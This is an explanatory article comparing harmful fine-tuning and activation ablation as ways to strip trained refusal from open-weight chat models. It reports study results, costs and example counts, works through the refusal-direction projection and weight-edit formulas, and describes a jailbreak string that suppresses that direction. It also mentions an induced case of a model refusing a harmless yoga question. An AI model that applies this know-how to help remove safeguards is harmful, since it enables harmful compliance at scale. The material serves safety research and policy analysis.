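# Activation ablation and harmful fine-tuning compared as ways to remove model safeguards

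## What are model safeguards, and who is able to remove them?

A safeguard is anything a developer puts in place to stop an AI model from helping with harm, such as writing malware or planning an attack. The most familiar safeguard in chat models like ChatGPT, Llama or Qwen is trained refusal, in which the model responds to a harmful request with some version of "I can't help with that". Training produces this behaviour by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone who has the weights can change this behaviour by adjusting them again.

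There are two main ways to remove a model's safeguards. Harmful fine-tuning trains the model further, usually on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, until it stops refusing. Activation ablation, popularly called abliteration, came out of interpretability research (the study of a model's internal workings) in 2024. It deletes the one component of the model's internal signals that refusal depends on, without further training.

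Activation ablation and harmful fine-tuning matter most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and change. These models are now fairly capable, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that they trail the best closed models by about four months on average. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international research agenda, gives a range of 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability.

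### How a chat model learns to refuse

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a language model. The developer runs the model over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gradually adjusts its weights so that it predicts the next token better. The model learns most of what it will ever know about chemistry, law or programming at this stage. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite evidence for this in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, and add that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. A pretrained model is not yet a chat model. It may well continue a question with five more questions, because many web pages contain lists of questions.

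The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a far smaller and more selective set of examples. Some of these are demonstrations, which are written conversations in which an assistant does what the user asked. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually follows. People rate the model's answers, and the training adjusts the weights to make the kind of answer they rated highly more likely. The model learns to refuse in the same way, because some of the requests are harmful and people give polite refusals of those requests high ratings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, calls human approval a flawed proxy for good behaviour because the people giving it make mistakes and have biases.

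This second round of training changes which requests the model answers, but it doesn't delete what the model learned in the first. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* by measuring models' knowledge separately from their willingness to answer. They measured knowledge with a multiple-choice test of nearly 4,000 questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The questions are harmless, so models seldom refuse them. The researchers also took whichever of the four options the model rated most probable as its answer, which gave them a result even when the model would have refused. To measure willingness, they gave the same models openly dangerous requests and recorded the compliance rate, which is the share of requests a model answers instead of refusing.

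Most of the original Llama 3 models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests. With the safeguards removed, compliance rose to as much as 95%. Scores on the biology part of the knowledge test did not change significantly. They ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, compared with 25% for guessing. Refusal had therefore been blocking access to knowledge the models already had, and the larger models had more of it.

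The study covers two model families, both with ordinary safety training, and a multiple-choice score is only a rough measure of the ability to help somebody build a weapon. Still, the scores weren't low before the safeguards were removed, which suggests that refusal training doesn't work by erasing knowledge.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A model's weights are the numerical values that it learns in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output, according to a 2024 report on open models by the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency. A large model has billions of weights, and they stay fixed while the model runs.

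The model's weights are arranged in layers that run in sequence. Each token of the prompt enters the first layer as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer uses the vector it receives and information from earlier tokens to compute a new vector, then adds the two together. The running total is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector computed at a given layer for a given token, so activations change with the prompt even though the weights stay the same.

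Suppose a toy model has two layers and a residual stream of three numbers (real models have thousands), and a user asks it how to break into a neighbour's house. The last token of the request enters as (1, 0, 2). The first layer computes (0, 3, 0) and adds it, which makes (1, 3, 2). The second layer adds (2, 1, −1), which makes (3, 4, 1), and the model uses this final vector to choose the first word of its reply. Suppose also that the middle number is high whenever a request is harmful, and that a high middle number makes "Sorry" the most likely first word. Here the middle number is high, at 4, so the model refuses.

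Fine-tuning could undo this by changing the weights, perhaps so that the first layer no longer adds its 3. Ablation would hold the middle number at zero throughout and let the layers compute the other numbers. In a real model, the signal is spread across many numbers that rise and fall together in a fixed proportion, which is why researchers call it a direction. The refusal direction is the one along which harmful and harmless requests differ and on which refusal depends.

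### What survives when the weights are public

Trained refusal is one of several safeguards. Dombrowski and colleagues sort safeguards into four groups: limits on a model's capabilities, training that shapes its behaviour, controls on the model while it runs, and rules about who may use it. Whether a safeguard is in the weights or outside them matters most for removal.

Trained refusal is a safeguard built into the model itself. So is the effect of data filtering, in which the developer removes hazardous material from the pretraining text so that the model never learns it.

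The safeguards around a model exist only while a company hosts it, meaning that the company runs the model on its own servers and users reach it through a web page or an API (a channel through which other programs send requests). The company can then screen requests with an input filter and answers with an output filter, keep logs, and ban users who abuse the service. It can also undo an update. Casper and colleagues recount that OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, learned from outside testers that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and went back to the old one.

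None of this carries over to a published model. A developer may offer a filter for download alongside the weights, but it is a separate program that users can choose not to run. The developer has no logs of what users do and no accounts to ban. It also can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had over three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a real obstacle for casual users, though a determined user will find a copy elsewhere.

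After a model's weights are released, the only safeguards that remain are those built into the weights. Safety training survives release, and so do the effects of filtering the training data. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore slightly overstates the case when it calls safety training the only mitigation that still applies. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found data filtering more than ten times as resistant to tampering as protections that developers add after pretraining. But most open-weight models rely on trained refusal, and their developers report its strength as measured on the unmodified model. The French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4 in October 2026 and, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, claims that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks. All the test results are Mistral's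 own, and even if the figure is right, it doesn't show how the model will behave after someone else modifies it.

The decision to publish the weights is therefore a developer's last point of control, and some developers now treat it that way. Z.AI, the Chinese company that co-wrote the framework of Tse and colleagues, let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model first and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. DeepSeek has since adopted a framework that sets conditions for future releases and allows restrictions on opening the weights, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

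### Three kinds of access

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open. For removing safeguards, these can be grouped into three.

| Access | What the user can do | Harmful fine-tuning | Activation ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with a hosted model | Send prompts and read answers | Not possible | Not possible |
| Fine-tuning through a provider's service | Upload training examples and use the resulting model on the provider's servers | Possible, if it gets past the provider's checks | Not possible |
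| Holding the weights | Run, inspect and change the model | Possible | Possible |

Someone who can only chat with a model may still get harmful answers through a jailbreak, a prompt worded to avoid a refusal. The Singapore document cites a 2025 study that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on 19 commercial models. But a jailbreak doesn't remove the safeguard, and the provider can patch the weakness or close the account.

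A fine-tuning service lets customers change a model without seeing its weights. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a private copy of the model on them, and the customer then uses that copy. In 2023 Zhan and colleagues removed the refusal training of GPT-4, a closed model, this way. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) concludes from that case that the problem isn't confined to open weights, but that when the weights are public, removal is far cheaper and nobody can reverse it.

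This middle route is also becoming less available. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page records that the company notified customers in May 2026 of changes to self-serve fine-tuning. According to the notice, which a customer posted on OpenAI's forum under the title *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, active customers can start new training jobs only until January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

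Activation ablation cannot be done through a service that takes in examples and returns text. It requires reading a model's activations and then altering them, or making an equivalent edit to the weights, and such a service gives users access to neither the activations nor the weights. Someone who stole a closed model's weights could do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies no publicly confirmed case of such a theft as of December 2025.

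Someone who has a model's weights still needs the hardware and skill to use them. Every example in the documentation of Mistral Large 4, which has about a trillion weights, runs on eight graphics processors, which few people have at home. Tse and colleagues distinguish four tiers of actor by skill and resources: ordinary users, who don't modify weights at all; skilled developers with a single machine and public tools; professional teams; and organisations with the resources of an AI developer. They stress how the tiers interact more than any one tier. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, which an ordinary user can then download and run with no more skill than any other model requires. This already happens on a large scale. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards.

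### Marginal risk

If people could already remove these models' safeguards by fine-tuning, how much difference does a second method make? Researchers usually approach such questions through marginal risk, the risk that something adds beyond what people could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea for open models, comparing them with closed models and older technology such as web search. It examines seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams and biological weapons, and finds that past studies mostly failed to make that comparison clearly.

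The NTIA counts a risk of open weights as marginal only if it is greater than each of these: the risk from similar models whose weights are not public, the risk from other technologies or less capable AI models, and the risk from weights that are already public. Under the last condition, each release becomes part of the baseline for judging later ones.

The same reasoning applies to methods of tampering with models. The baseline for activation ablation is a world that already has jailbreaks, harmful fine-tuning, and downloadable models stripped of their safeguards. If fine-tuning already produces a compliant model at little expense, a second method adds risk only to the extent that it works for people who could not use fine-tuning or produces a better model.

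The NTIA points out that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another just as unsafe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that small marginal risks can add up to a large total risk over many releases, even when each release looks acceptable on its own.

Harmful fine-tuning and activation ablation can differ in four ways that matter for marginal risk. The first is the computing power and money that a removal takes. The second is the data that a person has to find or write beforehand as examples. The third is side effects, because a model that has stopped refusing but has also become less competent is less useful to someone with a harmful purpose. The fourth is skill, which would matter most if everyone had to do the work alone but matters much less once one capable person has posted the result.

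## How does harmful fine-tuning undo safety training?

Harmful fine-tuning uses much the same procedure that taught the model to refuse. Each training example pairs a request with the answer the trainer wants. The model reads the request and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the first token in the wanted answer, and does the same for each later token.

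The adjustments reduce a quantity called the loss, which is high when the model gives the wanted answer a low probability. For a request x and an answer consisting of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on:

loss = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − …

Here p(y₂ | x, y₁) is the probability of the second token, given the request and the first token. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while a token with a probability of 0.001 adds about 6.9. After refusal training, "Sure" is a very unlikely reply to a request for malware, so examples of compliance start with a high loss and cause large adjustments.

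The change spreads to requests that were not in the training data, because a model has no separate set of weights for each request. An adjustment that makes the model more likely to comply with one harmful request tends to do the same for others. Yang, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Shadow Alignment* (2023) on eight open-weight chat models. They fine-tuned each one on 100 harmful examples, then asked it 200 questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, three subjects excluded from the training data. Llama-2-13B-Chat answered none of these questions before the fine-tuning and 99.5% of them afterwards.

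The training examples were also all in English, and each had one request and one answer. The fine-tuned Llama model still answered 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French, up from about 19% in each language. Of 30 longer conversations, 28 were still unsafe at the second exchange.

### LoRA

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model, which takes far more memory than running the model because the training software must store extra running totals for each weight. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which avoids most of this extra memory use by training a small add-on to each weight matrix and leaving the matrix unchanged.

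A weight matrix W turns an incoming vector x into an outgoing vector Wx. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the output becomes:

h = Wx + BAx = (W + BA)x

A compresses x into a short list of numbers, whose length is the rank, and B expands that list back to full length. The number of trained values is the rank multiplied by the matrix's total number of inputs and outputs (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023).

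An 8,192 by 8,192 matrix holds 67,108,864 numbers. At rank 16, A and B each have 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 numbers, for a total of 262,144 trained numbers, or 1 for every 256 in the full matrix. A lower rank reduces the total further, as does adapting only some of the matrices. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, *LoRA* reports training 10,000 times fewer numbers than full fine-tuning and using a third of the memory.

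The add-on in this example can shift the matrix's output along only 16 of 8,192 directions. That limit would be a serious obstacle if removing refusal required reorganising the whole model, but some evidence suggests that LoRA damages safety even more than full fine-tuning does. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) compared the two methods on LLaVA, a model that handles both images and text, using training data that happened to contain some harmful samples. The LoRA versions answered more harmful requests. After retraining without the harmful samples, the two methods gave similar results, which suggests that LoRA picks up a small amount of harmful data more readily. However, this evidence comes from a single, early family of models.

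### The 2023 studies

*Shadow Alignment* was one of four studies from October and November 2023 that showed how little it takes to remove a model's safeguards with harmful fine-tuning. Two of the others used OpenAI's fine-tuning service on GPT models.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) reports experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, which they fine-tuned on their own machines. They tested both models on 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and only answers rated 5 counted as harmful. Ten training examples were enough to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training. Llama was somewhat more resistant. It gave harmful answers to 50% of the requests after ten examples and 80% after fifty, with no further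 change at a hundred.

*Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) found that the most capable model of the time resisted harmful fine-tuning no better than less capable models, at least on 59 test requests similar to those in the training data. The researchers also wrote 16 harder requests on more dangerous subjects. The fine-tuned model answered ten of these straight away and the other six only over longer conversations, in which the original GPT-4 kept refusing. The change therefore generalised beyond the training examples, but less completely as requests became less similar to them.

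In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) used LoRA on a single graphics processor to fine-tune Llama 2-Chat 70B, the most capable open-weight model when it was released. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful questions, and the fine-tuned one refused 5. The researchers then added 103 questions about copyright, which their training data did not cover, and the fine-tuned model refused 1.9% of the full set. They published neither the model nor the data, but *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024), a follow-up from the same organisation, Palisade Research, puts the data at about 5,000 question-and-answer pairs.

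| Study | Model | Harmful examples | Reported cost | Harmful requests answered, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | Under $0.20 | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 10 | Not given | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 100 | One hour on a graphics processor | 0% | 99.5% |
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 340 | Under $245 | 6.8% | 94.9% |
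| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B | About 5,000 | Under $200 | 5% | 99.4% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable. Qi's team counted only answers with the highest harm rating, whereas Zhan and colleagues also counted answers that came with a warning against acting on them. Lermen and colleagues counted refusals, so a compliant but useless answer would have raised their figure. The costs are not strictly comparable either. The 20 cents covers only OpenAI's fee, while the figures for GPT-4 and the 70B model include producing the examples. For GPT-4, the largest expense was paying people to write the requests.

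These differences are small compared with the effect itself. Yang and colleagues put Llama 2's safety data at about 100,000 examples, and fine-tuning on 100 examples was enough to undo its effect. None of the four studies found more than a minor loss of general ability.

### What later work confirmed and changed

Newer open-weight models were no harder to change. Volkov removed the refusals of the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 in five minutes, using less than 50 cents of rented computing. The 70-billion-weight version took 45 minutes and less than $2.50. The result was an add-on of under 100 megabytes that anyone could attach to their own copy of the model. Dombrowski and colleagues, who found that Llama 3's compliance rose while its knowledge stayed the same, fine-tuned their models on just 51 harmful examples.

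Zhan and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI and later reran their method on its hosted fine-tuning service. This time, the company's filters caught some of the harmful requests but still let the training examples through. OpenAI has since begun to close self-serve fine-tuning altogether.

The developer of an open-weight model can't make such corrections after release, but it can do the fine-tuning itself before release and test the resulting model. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues looked for such tests in the public reports of Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations of its models. Meta and Alibaba had reported some, but apparently only of models with their safeguards intact.

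OpenAI did test for this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) went beyond removing refusals and trained the model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and cybersecurity. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and on hacking exercises in which a model has to break into a system to find hidden text. The resulting models still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below "High", the capability level at which the company's risk framework requires stronger safeguards. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology.

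OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that on most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the same level. This marginal risk reasoning helped persuade OpenAI to go ahead with the release. It relies on OpenAI's tests of its own model and on the models available for comparison in August 2025.

### Why so few examples are enough

Part of the answer is that the model already has the knowledge it needs to comply with harmful requests, so fine-tuning only has to stop it from refusing. This explains why the fine-tuning examples needn't contain much information, but not why the model stops refusing so quickly after developers trained it so extensively to refuse.

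In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which they call shallow safety alignment. Suppose that a model without safety training opens its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" 70% of the time, and that 90% of the replies that open this way are harmful. The model then gives a harmful answer this way 63% of the time. Safety training can reduce that to 0.09% by making the model open with "Sure" only 0.1% of the time, even if 90% of those replies are still harmful. Fine-tuning can then undo the safety training just by making the model likely to open with "Sure" again.

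The safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When researchers started the replies of the base version, which has had no safety training, with the opening words of a refusal, the share of its answers that were harmful fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%, depending on the words. A base model already continues a refusal once it has started, because that is how such sentences continue in ordinary text, so safety training has to supply little more than the opening.

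Conversely, when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained model continued it 42% of the time. They also compared the safety-trained and base models' predictions at each position in a set of harmful answers using KL divergence, which is zero where two models make the same predictions. The two models differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that.

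The most direct evidence comes from measurements taken during harmful fine-tuning. With 100 harmful examples, the loss was highest at the first few tokens, which therefore produced the largest adjustments to the model. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two rounds of adjustment, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The researchers then repeated harmful fine-tuning while holding the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values. Only 4.6% of answers were harmful, compared with 88.9% without the constraint. Most of the damage therefore seems to happen at the early tokens, at least in Llama 2 and in Google's Gemma, which gave similar results.

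Qi and colleagues think safety training stops at the opening of an answer because of the data. People who write demonstrations don't start to explain how to build a bomb and then refuse. Reinforcement learning rates only the answers the model produces, and a model that reliably opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening to penalise. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) traces the effect to a training signal that is concentrated on early tokens and weakens later in the answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes it to the tendency of language models to continue in keeping with the existing text. On that account, the weakness isn't confined to the opening, because harmful text later in an answer can also lead the model to continue harmfully.

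One result in the 2024 paper fits the theory less well. The researchers gave Llama-2-7B-Chat extra training on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. This made the safety training deeper. Given five tokens of a harmful answer, the new model continued it only 2.8% of the time, compared with 42% before. But harmful fine-tuning still broke the new model, though less thoroughly in several of the tests. If a few examples suffice only because safety training is shallow, the deeper model should have resisted better. But the deepening was itself a short round of fine-tuning, with 256 safety examples, so it may have been as easy to undo as any other.

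Later measurements suggest that "a few tokens deep" describes the model's output better than its internal activations. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined activations partway through harmful answers. At ordinary tokens, the activations gave only a weak sign that the answer was harmful. When the markers that normally open the assistant's turn were inserted, the activations at those markers clearly distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, and the distinction became clearer as the answer got longer. A model well into a harmful answer can therefore still carry a strong internal signal of harm that has little influence on its next word.

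Safety training can also affect text beyond the opening of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a standard method with one that introduces the training material in stages. Between the 20th and the 100th token, the staged method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly on average across three models. The standard method still had some effect on those later tokens, so its effects on the opening and the rest of a response differ in degree.

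The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) is similarly cautious about the broader idea that training after pretraining changes refusal more readily than knowledge or reasoning. It finds that the evidence fits this idea in selected models and settings, but is insufficient to show that such training affects only style. The shallow-alignment account is best supported for the 2023 and 2024 models on which Qi's team tested it. It explains well why harmful fine-tuning works so quickly, but the failure of the deepened model suggests that shallow alignment isn't the only cause.

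### Harmless data can weaken refusal too

Fine-tuning can damage refusal even when nobody intends it. In their 2023 study, Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers. With one collection, the rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. With another, it rose from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. A third collection, which paired instructions with images, raised the Llama model's rate from 0% to 18.8%. These increases are much smaller than those from harmful examples, but they are large for a customer who only wanted a better assistant. In both models, refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others.

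How much of its safety training a model loses depends heavily on the model and the fine-tuning data, as the 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues shows. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and a Gemma model of about the same size on three narrow tasks. Before fine-tuning, both models gave harmful answers to fewer than 2% of the requests.

| Training task | Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful answers afterwards | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, harmful answers afterwards |
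|---|---|---|
| Summarising conversations | 23.4% | 2.0% |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 2.8% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% |

Gemma lost almost none of its safety, and training on mathematics hardly affected either model. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a way to preserve refusal during fine-tuning, however, reports a substantial loss of safety in two newer models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after LoRA training on the same set of mathematics problems. Harmful data caused a greater loss. The models, training method and safety tests all differed between the two studies, so it's hard to say which difference matters. But the results show that little damage to an earlier model doesn't guarantee that the same kind of data is safe for a newer one.

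Researchers haven't settled why harmless data has this effect. The 2023 study suggests that the model may lose some of its earlier training as it learns something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It also suggests that helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict, so that training only on helpful answers leads the model to favor helpfulness. Another possible cause, based on the shallow-alignment account, is that harmless examples also affect the opening tokens of an answer, where refusal begins.

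*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) locates the damage in a mechanism near the model's output that steers harmful requests towards a refusal. On this view, fine-tuning disrupts the steering but leaves much of the rest intact, which would explain why refusals can be recovered afterwards. It would also fit the finding that models still detect harm well into an answer they should have refused.

Dombrowski and colleagues treat such accidental removal as a separate threat, and their toolkit includes harmless training data for measuring it. They worry that a well-meaning developer might adapt an open-weight model to an ordinary task and publish the result or offer it as a service. Other people could then use it for requests the original model would have refused.

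## How does activation ablation remove refusals?

Activation ablation came from research into how models produce refusals, whereas harmful fine-tuning works without that knowledge. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found, in each of 13 open-weight chat models, a direction in the residual stream on which refusal depends. Deleting this direction made the models answer harmful requests, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless ones.

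### Finding the direction

The researchers ran each model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, recorded the activations, and averaged them within each set. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

r = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

Averaging each set largely cancels out the differences in subject and wording between requests, while whatever the harmful requests have in common remains.

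Suppose a toy model's activations have only two numbers, which average (10, 5) on harmful requests and (4, −3) on harmless ones. The difference is (6, 8), which has a length of 10. Dividing by that length gives the unit vector r = (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction but a length of 1.

A real model gives many candidate directions, because it computes an activation at every layer for every token. The researchers tried the candidates on additional requests and kept the one that best controlled refusal while changing little else about the model. They ran their main tests on requests they had not used to find or choose the direction.

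### Why two tests support a causal claim

The direction is a difference between averages, so it might only correlate with refusal. Harmful requests also differ from harmless ones in vocabulary and tone, and the direction might reflect one of those differences instead. To test whether it causes refusal, the researchers intervened on it in two ways.

In the first test, the researchers deleted the direction while each model responded to 100 harmful requests. Refusals fell sharply. In the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, the share of replies with a stock refusal phrase such as "I cannot" dropped from 95% to 1%. A separate classifier rated 97% of the replies safe before the deletion and 15% afterwards. The two measures differ partly because a reply can be harmless without being a refusal. For example, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, one altered model explained that the Earth is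 round.

In the second test, the researchers did the reverse and added the direction to the activations while the models responded to 100 harmless requests. The models began to refuse those too. Gemma 7B, a Google model, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

Deleting the direction stops refusals and adding it causes them, and these two results together are hard to explain unless the direction has a causal role in refusal. Damage to the model could explain why deletion stops refusals, but not why adding more of the direction produces them. Any large disturbance might cause refusals, but that wouldn't explain why deleting this direction stops ordinary ones. The altered models also stayed coherent and kept most of their benchmark scores, which counts against general damage.

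Arditi and colleagues also studied an existing jailbreak, a string of apparently meaningless text that makes a small Qwen model comply with harmful requests when added to them. The string reduced the activations' component along the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless request, while random strings of the same length left it high. With the jailbreak string added, the parts of the model that contributed most to the direction attended less to the request and more to the string. This result covers only one string in one model, but it suggests that some jailbreaks temporarily suppress the same component that ablation removes.

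### The projection

Ablation deletes a direction by projection. For an activation x and a unit vector r:

x′ = x − r(r·x)

The dot product r·x measures how much of x lies along r. Multiplying r by this amount gives the component of x along r, which the formula subtracts.

In the toy model, suppose a harmful request produces x = (5, 5). Then r·x = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, and the part of x along r is 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6). Subtracting this part from x leaves x′ = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r because 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0.

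The same formula leaves the average harmless activation, (4, −3), unchanged because 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × (−3) = 0. It turns the average harmful activation, (10, 5), into (4, −3), so the two averages become identical. The result is less exact in real models, but Arditi and colleagues found that ablation similarly moves harmful activations towards harmless ones and changes the harmless ones relatively little.

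They also tried subtracting a fixed amount of r from the activations at a single layer. This stopped refusals about as well as projection, but it pushed the activations of harmless requests away from their normal range and made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. Projection avoids most of this problem because it removes only as much of r as an activation contains.

Ablation has to repeat the projection at every layer and for every token while the model runs. Otherwise, a later layer could add the component back.

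### Making the change permanent

Editing the weights has the same effect and only has to be done once. The residual stream is the sum of a token's starting vector and everything the layers add to it, so if none of these has a component along r, the stream doesn't either.

Suppose that a weight matrix W takes an input t and adds Wt to the residual stream. The edit replaces W with:

W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

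Here rᵀW is a row of numbers that measure how far each column of W points along r. The formula applies the same projection to the columns of W instead of to an activation.

Suppose W has rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), and t = (1, 2). The original matrix adds Wt = (5, 5). The row rᵀW is (3, 2), so the edit subtracts a matrix with rows (1.8, 1.2) and (2.4, 1.6). The new matrix W′ has rows (−0.8, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.6), and it adds W′t = (0.8, −0.6), the same vector that the projection produced from (5, 5).

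The general proof takes one line. Let x be the residual stream just before the addition, with no component along r, so that r·x = 0. Projecting the stream after the addition gives:

(x + Wt) − r(r·(x + Wt)) = x + Wt − r(rᵀW)t = x + W′t

The left side is ablation while the model runs, and the right side is what the edited matrix does by itself. The same argument then applies to each later addition in the model, provided that the edit covers everything that adds to the residual stream. An edited model is the same size as the original and needs no special software.

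### The link to LoRA

The edit subtracts r(rᵀW), the product of a column of numbers, r, and a row, rᵀW. Every row of the product is a multiple of rᵀW. In the example, (2.4, 1.6) is four thirds of (1.8, 1.2). The product therefore has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero change can have.

LoRA changes W to W + BA. If B is −r and A is rᵀW, then W + BA = W − r(rᵀW), which is the ablation edit. A rank-1 LoRA add-on could therefore make the same change as ablation if it covered the same matrices, and a rank-16 add-on would have far more capacity than the change requires.

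For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, B and A would each have 8,192 numbers. But B is the same for every matrix in the model, and A can be computed from r and the existing weights. So a single list of 8,192 numbers determines the whole edit, even in a model with tens of billions of weights.

The two methods can make the same kind of change to a model, but they find it differently. Ablation averages activations, which only requires running the model on requests, and then calculates the edit directly. Fine-tuning changes the model gradually by training it on compliant answers. It doesn't have to produce the same edit as ablation, because many other changes would also make compliance more likely.

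### The original results

Ablation reduced refusals in all 13 models. The models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights. Their developers had used different kinds of safety training.

To compare their method with other attacks, Arditi and colleagues tested six of the edited models on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard jailbreak benchmark. The benchmark's classifier labeled each reply by whether it did what the request asked. The results depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation.

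| Model | Unmodified, default system prompt | Ablated, default system prompt | Ablated, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's default system prompt instructs the model at some length to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. The researchers suspected this explained the difference, so they gave Llama 2's prompt to the ablated Qwen models. Ablation's success rate fell only slightly, from 79.2% to 75.5% for the 7B model and from 84.3% to 78.0% for the 14B model. They also tried 12 different system prompts on both 7B models. The success rate averaged 76.7% on Qwen and varied little, while on Llama 2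 it averaged 30.0% and varied widely.

Llama 2 therefore seems more responsive to system prompts in general. Ablation removed most of its default refusals, but the model could still refuse when its system prompt told it to avoid harmful content. That offers little protection for an open-weight model, since anyone running it can leave out the system prompt. The figures without a system prompt are therefore the better guide to ablation's effect when someone has the weights.

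### The direction in base models

Pretraining apparently produces a signal that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and safety training then connects that signal to refusal. Arditi and colleagues took the refusal direction from four chat models and looked for it in the corresponding base models. The base models' activations aligned closely with the direction on harmful requests and only weakly on harmless ones, much as in the chat models.

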